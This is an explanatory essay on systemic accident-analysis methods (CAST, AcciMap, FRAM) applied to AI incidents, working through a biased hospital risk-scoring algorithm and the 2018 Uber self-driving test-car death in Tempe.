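# CAST, AcciMap and FRAM applied to incidents involving AI

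## Accident analysis methods and components that learn from data

CAST, AcciMap and FRAM are methods for working out why an accident happened. Safety researchers developed them for hazardous work such as flying aircraft and running chemical plants. All three are systemic, meaning the analyst looks for causes in the interactions of people, machines, organisations and rules, and does not stop at one broken part or one person's mistake. More recently, researchers have tried them on accidents involving software that had learned its behaviour from data.

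Accident analysis aims to prevent similar accidents and leaves blame to the courts. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who created CAST, describes a further use in *Safety-III* (2026). She points out that every design rests on assumptions about how people will really work, and that accidents expose the false ones. For example, if several people slip while following a procedure meant to prevent slips, the designers misjudged how people would behave.

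### From the root cause to the system

For much of the twentieth century, investigators saw an accident as a chain of events. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, trace this view through the 1919 research on "accident-proneness", Heinrich's domino model of 1931 and the fault tree of 1962, in which the analyst works backwards from the accident through the combinations of faults that could have produced it. Investigators who hold this view look for the root cause, the event that started the chain, and expect that removing it would prevent the accident.

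In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) noted that accident reviews often name human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80% of cases. He attributed this to the fact that nobody follows work instructions to the letter, because whoever wrote them could not foresee local conditions or the other tasks competing for the worker's attention. Civil servants can even strike by following their rules exactly. An investigator who looks for a broken rule after an accident will therefore easily find one, and the person who broke it was probably following established practice.

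Leveson describes a real case in which a hospital nurse did not give a patient a required medication before surgery, and the patient was harmed. The nurse had never given that medication in similar cases, and no harm had followed. This operation was new to the hospital and did require the drug, but nobody had told her. The physician and nurse did not discuss the drug at handoff, the electronic health record did not specify who was responsible for it, and everyone involved thought someone else was giving it. The same thing happened three times before investigators looked at the whole arrangement. On the chain view, the root cause is the nurse's omission. Leveson concludes that "there is no such thing as a root cause", which is a stronger claim than the case requires, but the case does show that the first culprit an investigator finds is a poor guide to what the hospital should change.

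*Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, calls the habit of searching for a root cause "root cause seduction" and compares its results to a game of whack-a-mole, because each fix removes a symptom but leaves the process behind it in place. Its main example is Comair flight 5191, which in 2006 took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, one too short for the aircraft. Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot who analysed the crash, found no physical failure, so an investigator looking only for a faulty part would find nothing or blame the pilots. The crew believed they were on the right runway. Construction had changed the taxi route, but their chart did not show the change and the airline had not passed on the local notice about it. A single tired controller, doing two jobs, cleared them for takeoff while they stood at the wrong runway.

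The older approach is still in use. When Stanton and colleagues counted citations for eight methods in October 2018, fault tree analysis had far more than any other, though its citations had also had the longest time to accumulate.

### Rasmussen's picture of safety

Rasmussen's own example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open, flooded and capsized. The disaster killed 193 people, according to the British government's page *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015). The assistant boatswain, who should have closed the doors, was asleep in his cabin, according to The Maritime Executive's *Remembering the Herald of Free Enterprise*. The Los Angeles Times' *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line’s ‘Sloppiness’* reports that Justice Barry Sheen, who led the official inquiry,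 found a "disease of sloppiness" in the company's management from top to bottom. He also held the captain, the first officer and the assistant boatswain partly responsible, which is compatible with a systemic explanation of the accident.

Rasmussen looked for causes further back than the doors. He drew the loss of the ship as a tree, with branches for vessel design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, scheduling and the running of the ship. The ship was less stable because the shipyard had added heavy equipment, trucks came aboard overloaded and there were too many passengers. Managers moved the ferry from Calais to Zeebrugge, where the berth was different and the crew had to dock differently. Time pressure and standing orders affected how the captain planned and how the crew worked. Each decision saved someone money or time, but the people who made these decisions could not see the ones others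 were making.

From cases like this, Rasmussen built a general model in which safety depends on actors at every level of society. Governments pass laws, regulators and industry associations turn the laws into rules for particular kinds of workplace, companies turn the rules into policies, managers turn the policies into plans, and staff carry out the plans on a process that can hurt people. Information should travel back up through work logs, incident reports and safety reviews, so that people at higher levels know the state of the process they are trying to control. Technology changes faster than management, and legislation changes more slowly than both. He cites six to ten years as the time a detailed American safety rule typically took to write.

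Rasmussen also explained why a system that was safe at the start does not stay safe. He drew the freedom people have in how they do their jobs as a space with three boundaries, beyond which the firm goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unbearable, or the work is no longer safe. Pressure from managers to avoid bankruptcy and workers' tendency to avoid overwork together move the system toward the safety boundary. Extra defences help less than expected because a breach in one of several has no visible effect and goes unnoticed. How close one department is to danger then comes to depend on breaches in other departments. Eventually, an ordinary variation in someone's behaviour triggers the accident. Rasmussen argued that if a safety measure had blocked that trigger, another would very likely have caused the accident later.

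This last step is the boldest part of the theory and the hardest to test. Rasmussen based it on court reports about Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, and nobody can rerun those disasters with one trigger removed. It is more useful to investigators as a reason to keep looking after they find a first explanation than as a law about accidents.

Later researchers condensed the framework into seven tenets of accident causation. They speak of contributory factors, a contributory factor being any decision, action, omission or condition that helped bring the incident about. In the version that Stanton and colleagues apply to road collisions, the tenets run roughly as follows:

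1. An accident has several contributory factors, and a single poor decision does not explain it.
2. Many actors contribute through their decisions and actions, including people far from the scene.
3. The factors interact, and the interaction has effects that no one person or part would have had alone.
4. Actors and events at the different levels do not fit together as they should.
5. Communication and feedback between the levels are poor or missing.
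6. Under economic and other pressures, performance migrates over time from safe to unsafe.
7. Several triggering events coincide, each of them unlikely to do serious harm by itself.

### What the three diagrams show

A CAST diagram (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) shows who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up. An AcciMap shows the factors that contributed to one accident, arranged in levels from government down to equipment, with arrows from each factor to those it influenced. A FRAM diagram (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) shows the activities a system depends on and the links through which ordinary variation in one activity affects the others.

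CAST and AcciMap both draw on Rasmussen's framework. FRAM comes from resilience engineering, and its inventor, Erik Hollnagel, disagrees with Leveson about what an investigator should study. Hollnagel holds that things happen in basically the same way whether they end well or badly, so the investigator should first describe successful everyday work and then ask how its variations could combine to cause a loss of control. Leveson finds this close to meaningless. She replies that investigators already know why brakes usually stop a car and need to find out why the car did not stop this time. For brakes she seems to be right. The nurse's case supports her less, since leaving the medication out was the everyday successful practice, and an investigator who did not know that would have misread the omission. Learned software gives Hollnagel's view some further support, because a trained model computes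 its wrong answers in the same way as its right ones.

### Components that learn from data

A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data, while a conventional component follows rules that designers wrote. A spam filter trained on millions of sorted messages is a learned component, and a thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees is a conventional one. A learned component is never the whole system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) counts data pipelines, the user interface, logging, review procedures and the incentives of the people who run the system as parts of an "AI system". Four features of learned components matter when such a system has an accident.

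There is no written rule to compare a learned component's behaviour with. If a thermostat leaves a house at 12 degrees, an engineer can point to the rule it broke. When a spam filter puts a wedding invitation in the junk folder, the engineer has only the general aim that it should catch junk and let other mail through. Rasmussen's difficulty with analysing human work was that an investigator could always find a violated instruction. With a learned component, the investigator may find none, and has to ask instead who decided what behaviour was good enough, and on what evidence.

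A component that learns from data gives correct results only at some rate. Suppose that a camera at a supermarket checkout identifies fruit correctly 98 times in 100. When it mistakes nectarines for peaches and the customer is charged the wrong price, nothing has malfunctioned, because the camera is expected to make two errors in a hundred. With a thousand bags of fruit a day, the shop should expect about twenty such errors, and whether they do any harm depends on the price difference, the receipt and the assistant nearby. Kroll and colleagues argue that a good benchmark score is necessary but does not establish safety by itself, because the score describes a component and safety depends on the system around it.

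The behaviour can also change with an update or with new inputs. A phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face may fail to do so after a software update or when the owner wears a thick scarf. An analyst therefore needs to know which version was running and whether the inputs resembled those in training. Leveson warns that a hundred uneventful uses of a procedure do not show that it is safe once conditions change, and the same applies to a long run of good results from a trained model.

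Finally, it is hard to tell why a model produced a particular output. When a music service plays a sea shanty after a string quartet, its engineers can inspect every number in the model and still find nothing that the listener would recognise as a reason. Investigators could ask the nurse what she knew and what she had assumed. A chatbot will also give an explanation on request, but that explanation is another output that needs checking.

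People share three of these features. They also err at some rate, behave differently in new circumstances and cannot always give their reasons. This gives some reason to hope that methods devised for human work will also work for learned components.

None of the three methods requires the analyst to assume that a machine has goals or intentions. In CAST, the analyst records how a controller represented the state of the thing it controlled, which for a thermostat is just a temperature reading. Leveson requires that any controller, human or software, have information that a hazard exists if it is supposed to respond to it. An AcciMap entry records an action or condition and its consequences, and in FRAM an activity is the same whether a person or a program carries it out. The methods are therefore candidates for incidents involving AI, because an investigator can place a learned component in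 any of the diagrams without first settling whether it "wanted" anything. Experts disagree on that question, and the answer may not affect the repair.

Kroll and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from the same tradition. They reject talk of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, and hold that risk arises as components interact within specific, real systems. The methods do not support a conclusion this broad. An analyst can apply them without assuming anything about a system's goals, but this does not show whether the system has any. If there is evidence about its goals, the analysis should include it.

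Very few of the AI incidents catalogued so far have had a full analysis with CAST, AcciMap or FRAM. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of harms and near misses drawn from press reports, had indexed more than 1,200 incidents since November 2020, including 279 added in 2025 by the time of writing that October. Hoffmann's colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had annotated just over 200 by type of incident, kind of harm and other variables. Their framework relies on a "chain of harm" from the deployment of the AI to the injury. Hoffmann finds failures of human oversight and badly chosen settings along those chains, but classifying an incident takes much less work than reconstructing the decisions behind it. Much of the material for comparing the three methods therefore comes from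 studies of a single death, on a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

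## CAST, and its use on a hospital risk-scoring algorithm

In CAST, an accident is a loss of control, and the analyst tries to find out why the people and machines that should have kept control did not. Researchers have applied it to the Uber crash, which a later section covers, and to a trained model that hospitals used to choose which patients would get extra care. The model gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. The hospital case is small enough to follow through every step of the method.

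### Safety as a control problem

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is Leveson's theory of how accidents arise, and CAST is the procedure she built on it. Traditional safety engineering aims to stop parts from failing. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) sets the wider aim of keeping the system's behaviour within limits called safety constraints. For example, the pressure in a chemical reactor must never exceed a certain value. A broken valve can violate this constraint, but so can several valves that all work as designed and interact badly. On this view, risk depends on how well the system's controls can enforce the constraints.

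The theory is built from control loops. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, issues control actions to a controlled process, such as a machine or a team of workers. The controller uses feedback about the current state of the process to update its process model, which is its set of assumptions about the process, and chooses its next action based on that model. Leveson calls a person's process model a mental model. A program's process model may be only a few variables that it reads before acting. If the process model is wrong, the controller can do something dangerous even when its reasoning is faultless.

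An explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows how such a loop can go wrong. On 3 June 2014, operators were restarting a unit after a short stop to replace its catalyst. They warmed the reactors with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and produced gas while the operators were adding heat. A protection system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as its designers intended, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded.

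The operators were the controllers, heating was their control action, and the reactor was the controlled process. They had poor feedback because the reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect hot spots and the control system did not show how fast the temperature was rising. In their process model, the start-up was going too slowly, the alarms and pressure swings were normal, and ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. The plant's designers also believed this last point. Tests had shown the original catalyst to be safe with ethylbenzene, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests.

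Leveson, in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, objects to saying that a person or a program "failed" in such a case, because the word does not explain why the action was taken. She sorts unsafe control actions into four types: giving an action that creates a hazard, omitting a necessary one, giving one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and continuing one for too long or too short a time. Software does not wear out, and Leveson holds that it usually contributes to losses by doing exactly what its developers intended, in a system where that behaviour is unsafe. Most of these cases result from mistakes in the requirements.

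Control loops also form levels, from operators up to regulators, and together they make up the control structure. "Control" includes shared values and workplace culture as well as orders. Leveson draws one hierarchy for the development of a system and another for its operation, with information passing between them. She notes that Rasmussen's model covered operations and treated engineering only as an input. The difference matters for a learned component because training happens during development, often without the people who will use the component.

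### The five steps

Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, a summary of the handbook that Leveson published in 2019, sets out five steps:

1. **Basic information.** The analyst decides where the system ends, names the loss, the hazard and the safety constraints, and lists the events without conclusions or blame.
2. **Control structure.** The analyst draws the controls that existed for this type of hazard.
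3. **Each component's part in the loss.** For every controller, the analyst records what it contributed and why its behaviour seemed right at the time.
4. **Flaws of the structure as a whole.** These cut across the components and include poor communication, safety culture, economics and changes over time.
5. **Improvement programme.** The analyst recommends changes, assigns people to make them and sets up a way to check whether they worked.

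A hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss when outside conditions are unfavourable. *Root Cause Analysis?*, an Entropic Thoughts blog post based on the handbook, gives the example of a corrupted backup, which does no harm until the main system fails and someone needs it. The constraints in step 1 address hazards because the owner can keep the backup intact but cannot control when the main system fails.

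Most of the work is in step 3. For each controller, Leveson wants the analyst to record its responsibilities for preventing the loss, its unsafe control actions, the flaws in its process model, and the context in which it acted. Phrases such as "she should have" suggest that the analyst is judging with hindsight. Where evidence is missing, the analyst can record the question an investigator should have asked. Leveson did this repeatedly for Moerdijk because she was working from the Dutch Safety Board's finished report and could no longer obtain much of what she needed.

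CAST examines the one scenario that occurred, while STPA, the hazard analysis Leveson built on the same theory, is meant to find possible scenarios in advance. If engineers did an STPA before the accident, a CAST analyst can check whether they missed the scenario, whether they foresaw it but did not control it, or whether a later change made their analysis outdated.

### A survey of one hundred incidents

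Walsh and Schulker (2025), data scientists at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, applied CAST to AI in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*. Before analysing any case, they surveyed 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database, using the Georgetown centre's annotations to select those in which AI played a meaningful part and someone suffered or narrowly escaped tangible harm.

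They found 7 kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were death or injury and damage to property, mainly from AI in vehicles and other mobile systems but also from software that supports medical decisions. The usual hazard was failing to keep a minimum distance from something. Loss of freedom and loss of income or benefits were also common. These came mostly from systems that support decisions in courts, workplaces and social services, where the usual hazard was imposing a sanction or withholding a benefit.

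Walsh and Schulker conclude that neither the losses nor the hazards are specific to AI, but that the unsafe control actions, scenarios and solutions may be. The first claim is convincing, though partly because the categories are so broad. "Death or injury" would fit accidents involving any technology, and failing to keep a safe distance was a hazard long before cars had software. The finding is still useful, because a hospital or a transport company can start from its existing hazard lists. The second claim is conjecture, since the survey counted losses and hazards but not control actions. The 100 incidents also do not show how common each loss is among AI systems generally, because the database depends on press reports and Walsh and Schulker excluded intangible harms.

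### Incident 124, step by step

Walsh and Schulker chose incident 124 in the database as their worked example. Some health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give early, active treatment to patients with complex needs. The programmes are expensive, so places are limited. Developers trained a model on past insurance claims to predict each patient's future costs, and used predicted cost as a stand-in for medical need. Hospitals used the model to give every patient a risk score. They automatically enrolled patients above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to a doctor for evaluation.

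Some groups of people use less medical care than they need, so their claims understate how ill they are. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes and heart disease. One sees a specialist every month and runs up large bills. The other has no car, misses appointments and costs the insurer little. A model that predicts bills correctly will give the first patient a high score, perhaps at the 98th percentile, and the hospital will enrol him automatically. If the second patient scores at the 70th percentile, a doctor will review her case, but if she scores at the 50th, the rules won't prompt anyone to review it.

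Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues revealed the problem in a retrospective audit in 2019. They found that Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score, so other Black patients who were just as sick as white patients in the programme were probably being left out.

In step 1, Walsh and Schulker record the loss as death or injury. The hazard is that the system did not enrol high-risk patients in the programme, and the safety constraint is that it must enrol them. The Moerdijk investigation started from an explosion, but here Walsh and Schulker inferred the loss from a statistical disparity, and they name no patient who came to harm. When places are limited, any system will leave out some high-risk patients, so even a perfectly fair one could violate the constraint. The constraint also does not mention race, although race made the fault visible.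 A requirement that equally sick patients have an equal chance of a place would have addressed the fault more closely, and a hospital could test for it.

Step 2 produces a small diagram with four controllers. Administrators approve or reject the model, machine learning engineers train it, the algorithm enrols patients or refers them to doctors, and doctors enrol or release the patients they see. The patients are the controlled process, and the information comes from clinical data and past claims. Walsh and Schulker drew the boundary around the healthcare system and included no insurer or regulator, whereas Leveson's structure for Moerdijk went up to the Dutch authorities.

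Step 3 takes the controllers one at a time:

| Controller | Safety responsibility | Part in the loss | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Distribute medical resources effectively | Approved a model that predicted an imperfect stand-in for need | The model was a black box; they had no feedback on how well it worked in use |
| Engineers | Create a model that distributes resources effectively | Chose the imperfect stand-in | They knew little of the medical and social context; they had no better measure of need; they had no feedback from use |
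| Algorithm | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Did not assign such patients | It was predicting future claims, not future needs |
| Doctors | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Did not assign such patients | The model assigned patients automatically; they trusted it; they showed a similar bias |

In Leveson's terms, the administrators and engineers took actions that created a hazard, while the algorithm and the doctors did not take a necessary one. The table divides the explanation among all four, whereas a simpler account would cite only a "biased algorithm". The quality of the explanation depends on the table's last column, where some entries contain little detail.

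"Black-box model" is one of them. The administrators could have discovered the fault without seeing inside the model if they had known what it was trained to predict, which someone could have told them in one sentence. A CAST analyst would want to know whether they asked, whether the developers told them, and whether anyone thought the difference between cost and need worth mentioning. The doctors' "similar bias" is another. It is a factual claim about how doctors chose patients, but Walsh and Schulker give no figures for it. They also mention no interviews with the people involved, so these reasons look like plausible inferences from the public record. Writing open questions into the analysis, as Leveson does, would have made that clearer.

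The doctors' entry also combines two different situations. Automatic assignment explains why no doctor intervened above the 97th percentile. Between the 55th and 97th percentiles, doctors evaluated patients, and only trust in the score or their own bias could explain why they did not correct it. Patients below the 55th percentile never reached a doctor by this route, so the doctors' bias made no difference for them.

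For step 4, Walsh and Schulker name three flaws in the structure. First, its design gave the algorithm a great deal of authority over decisions. The algorithm could instead have given doctors a recommendation, shown them the score or the risk factors, or audited decisions that doctors had made themselves. Second, doctors, administrators and engineers got no feedback on how the model's decisions were turning out. Walsh and Schulker suggest the number of active chronic conditions among enrolled patients as a possible measure. Third, communication was lacking. Administrators and doctors did not know how the model assigned its scores, and the engineers did not have the doctors' knowledge of patients and their circumstances.

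The handbook's list for this step includes items that the analysis leaves out, most noticeably economics. Someone decided how many places the programme would have, and someone found it natural to measure need in money. The analysis includes the limited budget among the events in step 1 but does not return to it.

Step 5 consists of four recommendations:

1. Include subject-matter experts and diverse panels in the design and review of the algorithm.
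2. Train the model to predict something else, such as the number of active chronic conditions.
3. Collect and publish the results of the algorithm's decisions, with patients' identities removed, so that doctors, administrators and patients can see trends by group.
4. Explore other ways of dividing the work between the model and the doctors.

None of these has an owner or a date, although the handbook's fifth step includes assigning responsibility and checking the results. Using chronic conditions both as the new training target and as the measure of whether the programme works is also a problem. A condition usually enters a patient's record when a doctor diagnoses it, so people who rarely see a doctor are likely to have fewer conditions recorded than they have, just as they have fewer claims. The new target would probably still be better than cost, but a hospital that trained and checked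 the model on the same measure could repeat a milder version of the mistake without noticing. The proposed check also covers enrolled patients, although the harm falls on people outside the programme.

### The algorithm as a controller

In STAMP, anything that receives information and issues control actions can be drawn as a controller. The risk model qualifies because it took in patient data and enrolled people. Drawing it as a separate box with its own arrow to the patients shows that the model, not a doctor, made the decision to enroll patients above the 97th percentile. An analyst who treated the model as one of the doctors' tools could easily miss this.

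The algorithm's process model is harder to identify. The natural candidate is the risk score, since Leveson allows software to hold its process model in variables. But the score may have been a good estimate of future claims, and Walsh and Schulker do not suggest otherwise. It was wrong only as a measure of need, and people used it as one. On this reading, the false belief about the patients belonged to the engineers who chose the target and to the administrators and doctors who relied on the score. The incident then fits Leveson's usual pattern for software, in which a program does what its developers intended but the intention is wrong for the system.

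This helps explain why the algorithm's "why" is so short. The slide reads, "Essentially, the model was predicting future claims rather than future needs." It lists three reasons each for the engineers and the doctors, and two for the administrators. Slides shorten everything, but the human entries also contain a different kind of information, about what people knew, lacked and trusted. The algorithm's entry mostly repeats the engineers' part in the loss, since the model predicted claims because they had chosen claims as its target.

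A fuller entry might have recorded which data the model received about each patient, which of those data lowered the scores of Black patients, how accurately the model predicted costs for each group, and how many sick patients fell just below each threshold. The omission does limited harm here, because the main fault was in the prediction target, which the engineers had chosen and could have stated briefly. It would matter more if they had trained the model on an excellent measure of health and it had still given low scores to sick patients from one clinic because that clinic recorded diagnoses in an unusual way. An entry of the same length would record that the model predicted need badly for those patients, which would be true but would not help anyone repair the model. A later section discusses how much CAST can explain in such cases and what adaptations of STPA to AI may add.

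Leveson attaches responsibility, authority and accountability to controllers as the standard requirements of good management. The algorithm had authority, because it could enroll patients, but it could not be accountable in the way a manager is. Some person had to answer for what it did, and the diagram does not show who. Walsh and Schulker also give the algorithm and the doctors the same responsibility, in the same words. Shared duties like this are dangerous, as the case of the nurse and the missing medication showed. A doctor who trusts the algorithm to find the sickest patients has a reason to look less hard for them. Walsh and Schulker note the trust but do not list the overlap among the structure's flaws.

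Incident 124 also casts some doubt on their suggestion that unsafe control actions may be specific to AI. A clerk told to enroll the patients with the highest bills last year would have left out many of the same people. The trained model made the error harder to recognise, because "risk score", unlike "last year's bill", sounds like a medical judgement, and it let hospitals apply the error automatically to many patients. Those differences are important for prevention, but the unsafe action, leaving out a sick patient because her care had cost little, does not require machine learning.

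### What CAST added to the audit

Before Walsh and Schulker applied CAST to the algorithm, Obermeyer and colleagues had audited it, found the disparity and traced it to the use of cost as the training target. Walsh and Schulker's hazard, their account of claims and need, their explanation of why the algorithm behaved as it did, and their recommendation to change the target all follow from that audit. A hospital could have learned from the audit alone what to repair first.

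CAST raised the questions about everything around the model, and the most valuable answer concerns feedback. Changing the target would remove this error but would not prevent the next one, since every practical measure of need is imperfect. The disparity came to light only through a retrospective study, which suggests that the bad target stayed in use because nobody running the programme regularly compared scores with patients' health. Regular comparisons by group could also catch errors that no one has thought of yet.

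The finding about communication is reasonable but less specific. Doctors knew things about their patients that the engineers did not, and a meeting between the two groups might have exposed the gap between cost and need, though this is uncertain, particularly if the doctors shared the bias. The recommendation for expert and diverse panels could also appear in almost any review of an algorithm. The analysis itself might have benefited from such a panel. Both authors are data scientists, as was the third author of an earlier version, Walsh, Schulker and Davison (2025), and neither version names a clinician who took part.

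Walsh and Schulker's CAST analysis usefully showed that the hospital had let the model make the final decision for the highest scores, but the remedy, handing decisions back to doctors, is weak. They write that it would work "Only if doctors don't have the same bias", and their analysis found that the doctors did have it. If that is right, moving authority from the model to the doctors changes who makes the mistake. They sensibly conclude that a human in the loop does not eliminate the risk, because people may trust an algorithm too much or share its biases. The fourth recommendation therefore depends on the third, because a hospital would need good data on the outcomes of both the model's choices and the doctors' before it could decide how to divide the work.

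There is some evidence from other fields that investigators using CAST find things ordinary investigations miss. *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory (CAST)* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes workshops in which staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in groups of two to five, applied CAST to two real events with an expert's help and then compared their results with the official investigations. The participants reported that most of their findings, including reasons for unsafe human behaviour and wrong assumptions made by engineers, were absent from the official results. They agreed unanimously that the agency would benefit from the method. This is encouraging, but the comparison relied on the judgement of people who had just been taught CAST, and the report's lead author is a CAST instructor. A longer list of causes is also not necessarily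 better, and nobody tested whether acting on the extra findings would have prevented anything.

STPA has been tested more strictly. Leveson describes a comparison at a fertiliser plant where an incident had already occurred. Two expert teams studied the original design without knowing about the incident, one using STPA and the other using HAZOP, an older method that examines possible deviations from normal operation. The HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed a requirement for a valve that had contributed to a hydrogen fire. The STPA team anticipated the causes of the incident with less than half the people and in less than half the time. This is one case, reported by STPA's inventor, but the teams could not work backwards from a known answer. Walsh and Schulker, by contrast, began their analysis of incident 124 with the audit's finding already on their list of events. A comparable test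 would give analysts the hospital's procedures and the model's documentation, withhold the audit, and check whether they asked what the score was measuring.

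## AcciMap, and its use on the 2018 Uber test-vehicle death

An AcciMap starts with a row for regulators and another for government, so a gap there is easy to see. Walsh and Schulker's diagram of the hospital case had no blank rows to show that insurers and regulators were missing. Stanton and colleagues used AcciMap to study a death in Tempe, Arizona, where one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit a woman crossing the road in March 2018. Their map has 39 boxes leading to the collision, and only two of them concern how the car's software recognised her.

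### Rows, boxes and arrows

Rasmussen introduced the AcciMap in 1997 and demonstrated it on a crash in which a truck spilled oil into a reservoir. The usual layout comes from a paper he wrote with Inge Svedung in 2002, and it has six levels. Suppose that a delivery van skids on an icy bend and hits a wall. Starting at the bottom, an analyst might fill the levels like this:

1. Equipment and surroundings: the tyres are worn and there is ice on the road.
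2. Physical processes and actor activities: the driver takes the bend too fast.
3. Technical and operational management: a dispatcher plans a round that leaves no slack for bad weather.
4. Company management: the firm puts off buying tyres to save money.
5. Regulatory bodies and associations: inspectors rarely check vans of this size.
6. Government policy and budgeting: ministers have cut the inspectors' budget.

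Later analysts added two levels at the top, for national committees and international influences. This brings the total to eight and gives the bodies that write technical standards their own place.

Stanton and colleagues begin with an Actor Map, a chart of the people and bodies that share responsibility for safety, arranged on the same levels. For each actor, the analyst then asks what it did or failed to do that influenced the accident, and writes the answers in boxes. In HPOG's *Introduction to AcciMap*, a guide from a human-performance group in the oil and gas industry, the analyst instead reviews the data and fills the bottom rows first. Starting from the actors makes an analyst less likely to forget the legislature, but more likely to include a body whose influence nobody can trace.

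Each box holds one contributory factor, which does not have to be a mistake. Nobody is at fault for the ice on the bend.

Analysts differ on how strong a causal claim they make by drawing an arrow from one box to another. Stanton and Salmon (2020), in *Actor Map and AcciMap*, a short paper on the same crash, describe the wider influences as "necessary for the collision to occur", which implies that the collision would not have happened without them. That is plausible for some boxes, such as the car being in self-driving mode, but much less so for others, such as "competition to release first fully-autonomous vehicle", because Uber might have tested the same car on the same road even if it had no rivals.

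It seems safer to read an arrow in an AcciMap only as a claim of influence. It has no strength or probability attached, and when several arrows enter one box, the reader cannot tell whether the result required all of them or only one. A fault tree shows which with AND and OR gates. An AcciMap also records less than a CAST analysis about why people acted as they did. Stanton and colleagues note that it highlights decisions more than the factors that influenced them, and list this as a limitation, along with its failure to specifically identify what people perceived or believed.

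AcciMap has no built-in list of factor types. Analysts can therefore use it in any industry, but the factors they record depend on their judgement, and it is hard to combine results from many accidents when analysts use different words. HPOG's guide offers examples as prompts, which for the level of people's activities include fatigue, intoxication, false perceptions and misinterpretations. The last two would describe a self-driving car's software fairly well, although the guide means them for people. Other researchers have drawn up fixed lists for road freight and outdoor recreation, and *Road Collision Investigation Project* (Stanton, 2022) later developed such classifications for road collisions.

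Once the map is complete, the analyst goes through it level by level and asks what each level should change.

### The crash as investigators described it in 2018

Uber had planned to test its cars in California, where regulators required a permit. Uber argued that it did not need one because a driver would be on board, but the regulators disagreed and revoked the cars' registrations. Arizona's governor, who had made clear that he would allow testing without special permits, then encouraged the company to come to his state.

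Uber trained its operators for three weeks and had each of them work eight-hour shifts alone in a car. Operators had to watch the road, judge how the car was driving, take over in an emergency and record events of interest on a tablet in the centre console. They therefore had to look at the tablet without ever looking away from the road for long.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published its *Preliminary Report* in May 2018. According to the report, the car left Uber's garage at 9:14 p.m. on 18 March and had been under computer control for 19 minutes when it came up Mill Avenue on its second loop of the test route. The victim, whom Fortune (2018) names as Elaine Herzberg, was 49 and was walking her bicycle across the road about 360 feet from the nearest crosswalk. She wore dark clothing, and the bicycle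 had no side reflectors.

The car was travelling at 43 mph when its radar and lidar (which measures distance with pulses of infrared light) first detected Herzberg, about 6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and predicted a different path for her each time. With 1.3 seconds left, it determined that the car needed to brake hard. Uber had not enabled emergency braking under computer control, because it wanted to avoid erratic driving. It relied on the operator to act, but had not designed the system to alert her. The operator turned the wheel less than a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and began braking only after the impact. The self-driving system reported no faults, and the NTSB found that all aspects of it were operating normally.

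The car could have braked automatically in an emergency in two ways, but Uber had prevented both. Volvo had built the car with an emergency braking function, City Safety, which did not work while Uber's computer was driving. Uber's own software could identify the need for an emergency stop but could not carry one out.

Tempe police alleged that the operator was streaming the television programme *The Voice* on her phone. They counted 204 downward glances over 11.8 miles, with her eyes off the road for more than a quarter of the time. But she told investigators that she had been monitoring the self-driving system's display and had not used either of her phones until she called 911.

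### Nineteen actors on eight levels

Stanton and colleagues drew their map from this preliminary report and from news coverage. The final report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), came out later, and a later section compares all three methods with it. Their Actor Map has 19 entries:

| Level | Actors | Recommendations made |
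|---|---|---|
| International influences | International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | 2 |
| National committees | Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) | 2 |
| Federal and state government | Federal government, California, Arizona | 3 |
| Regulatory bodies and associations | California regulators, Arizona regulators | 3 |
| Company management and local government | Uber, Volvo, urban planners | 5 |
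| Technical and operational management | Uber engineers | 4 |
| Driving processes | Driver, pedestrian | 1 |
| Equipment and environment | Automated vehicle, road, median, junction, bicycle, signage | 1 |

Six of the nineteen actors are objects, such as the bicycle, which cannot share responsibility. The label "actor" is therefore loose, but including objects does lead the analyst to ask about them. The automated vehicle is a single entry at the bottom that includes its sensors, classifier and brakes. An analyst who asks what each actor contributed will therefore ask about the car as a whole, but may not ask how its classifier contributed.

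### The map from the top down

The top two levels of the AcciMap show that neither ISO nor SAE had technical standards that covered the case. Below them is a legal framework that allowed companies to test self-driving cars on public roads. The map also includes the governor's encouragement of testing and the economic growth that people expected from it. Stanton and colleagues present this expected growth as the governor's likely motive, without direct evidence of what the governor was thinking.

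California's regulators also appear on the AcciMap, because they asked Uber to get permits and then revoked its test vehicles' registrations. They were doing their job, and the crash suggests they were right to be careful. Their decision is still a contributory factor because it helped move the tests to Arizona. Not every box on an AcciMap marks a fault, so including this decision does not imply that California should have been more lenient.

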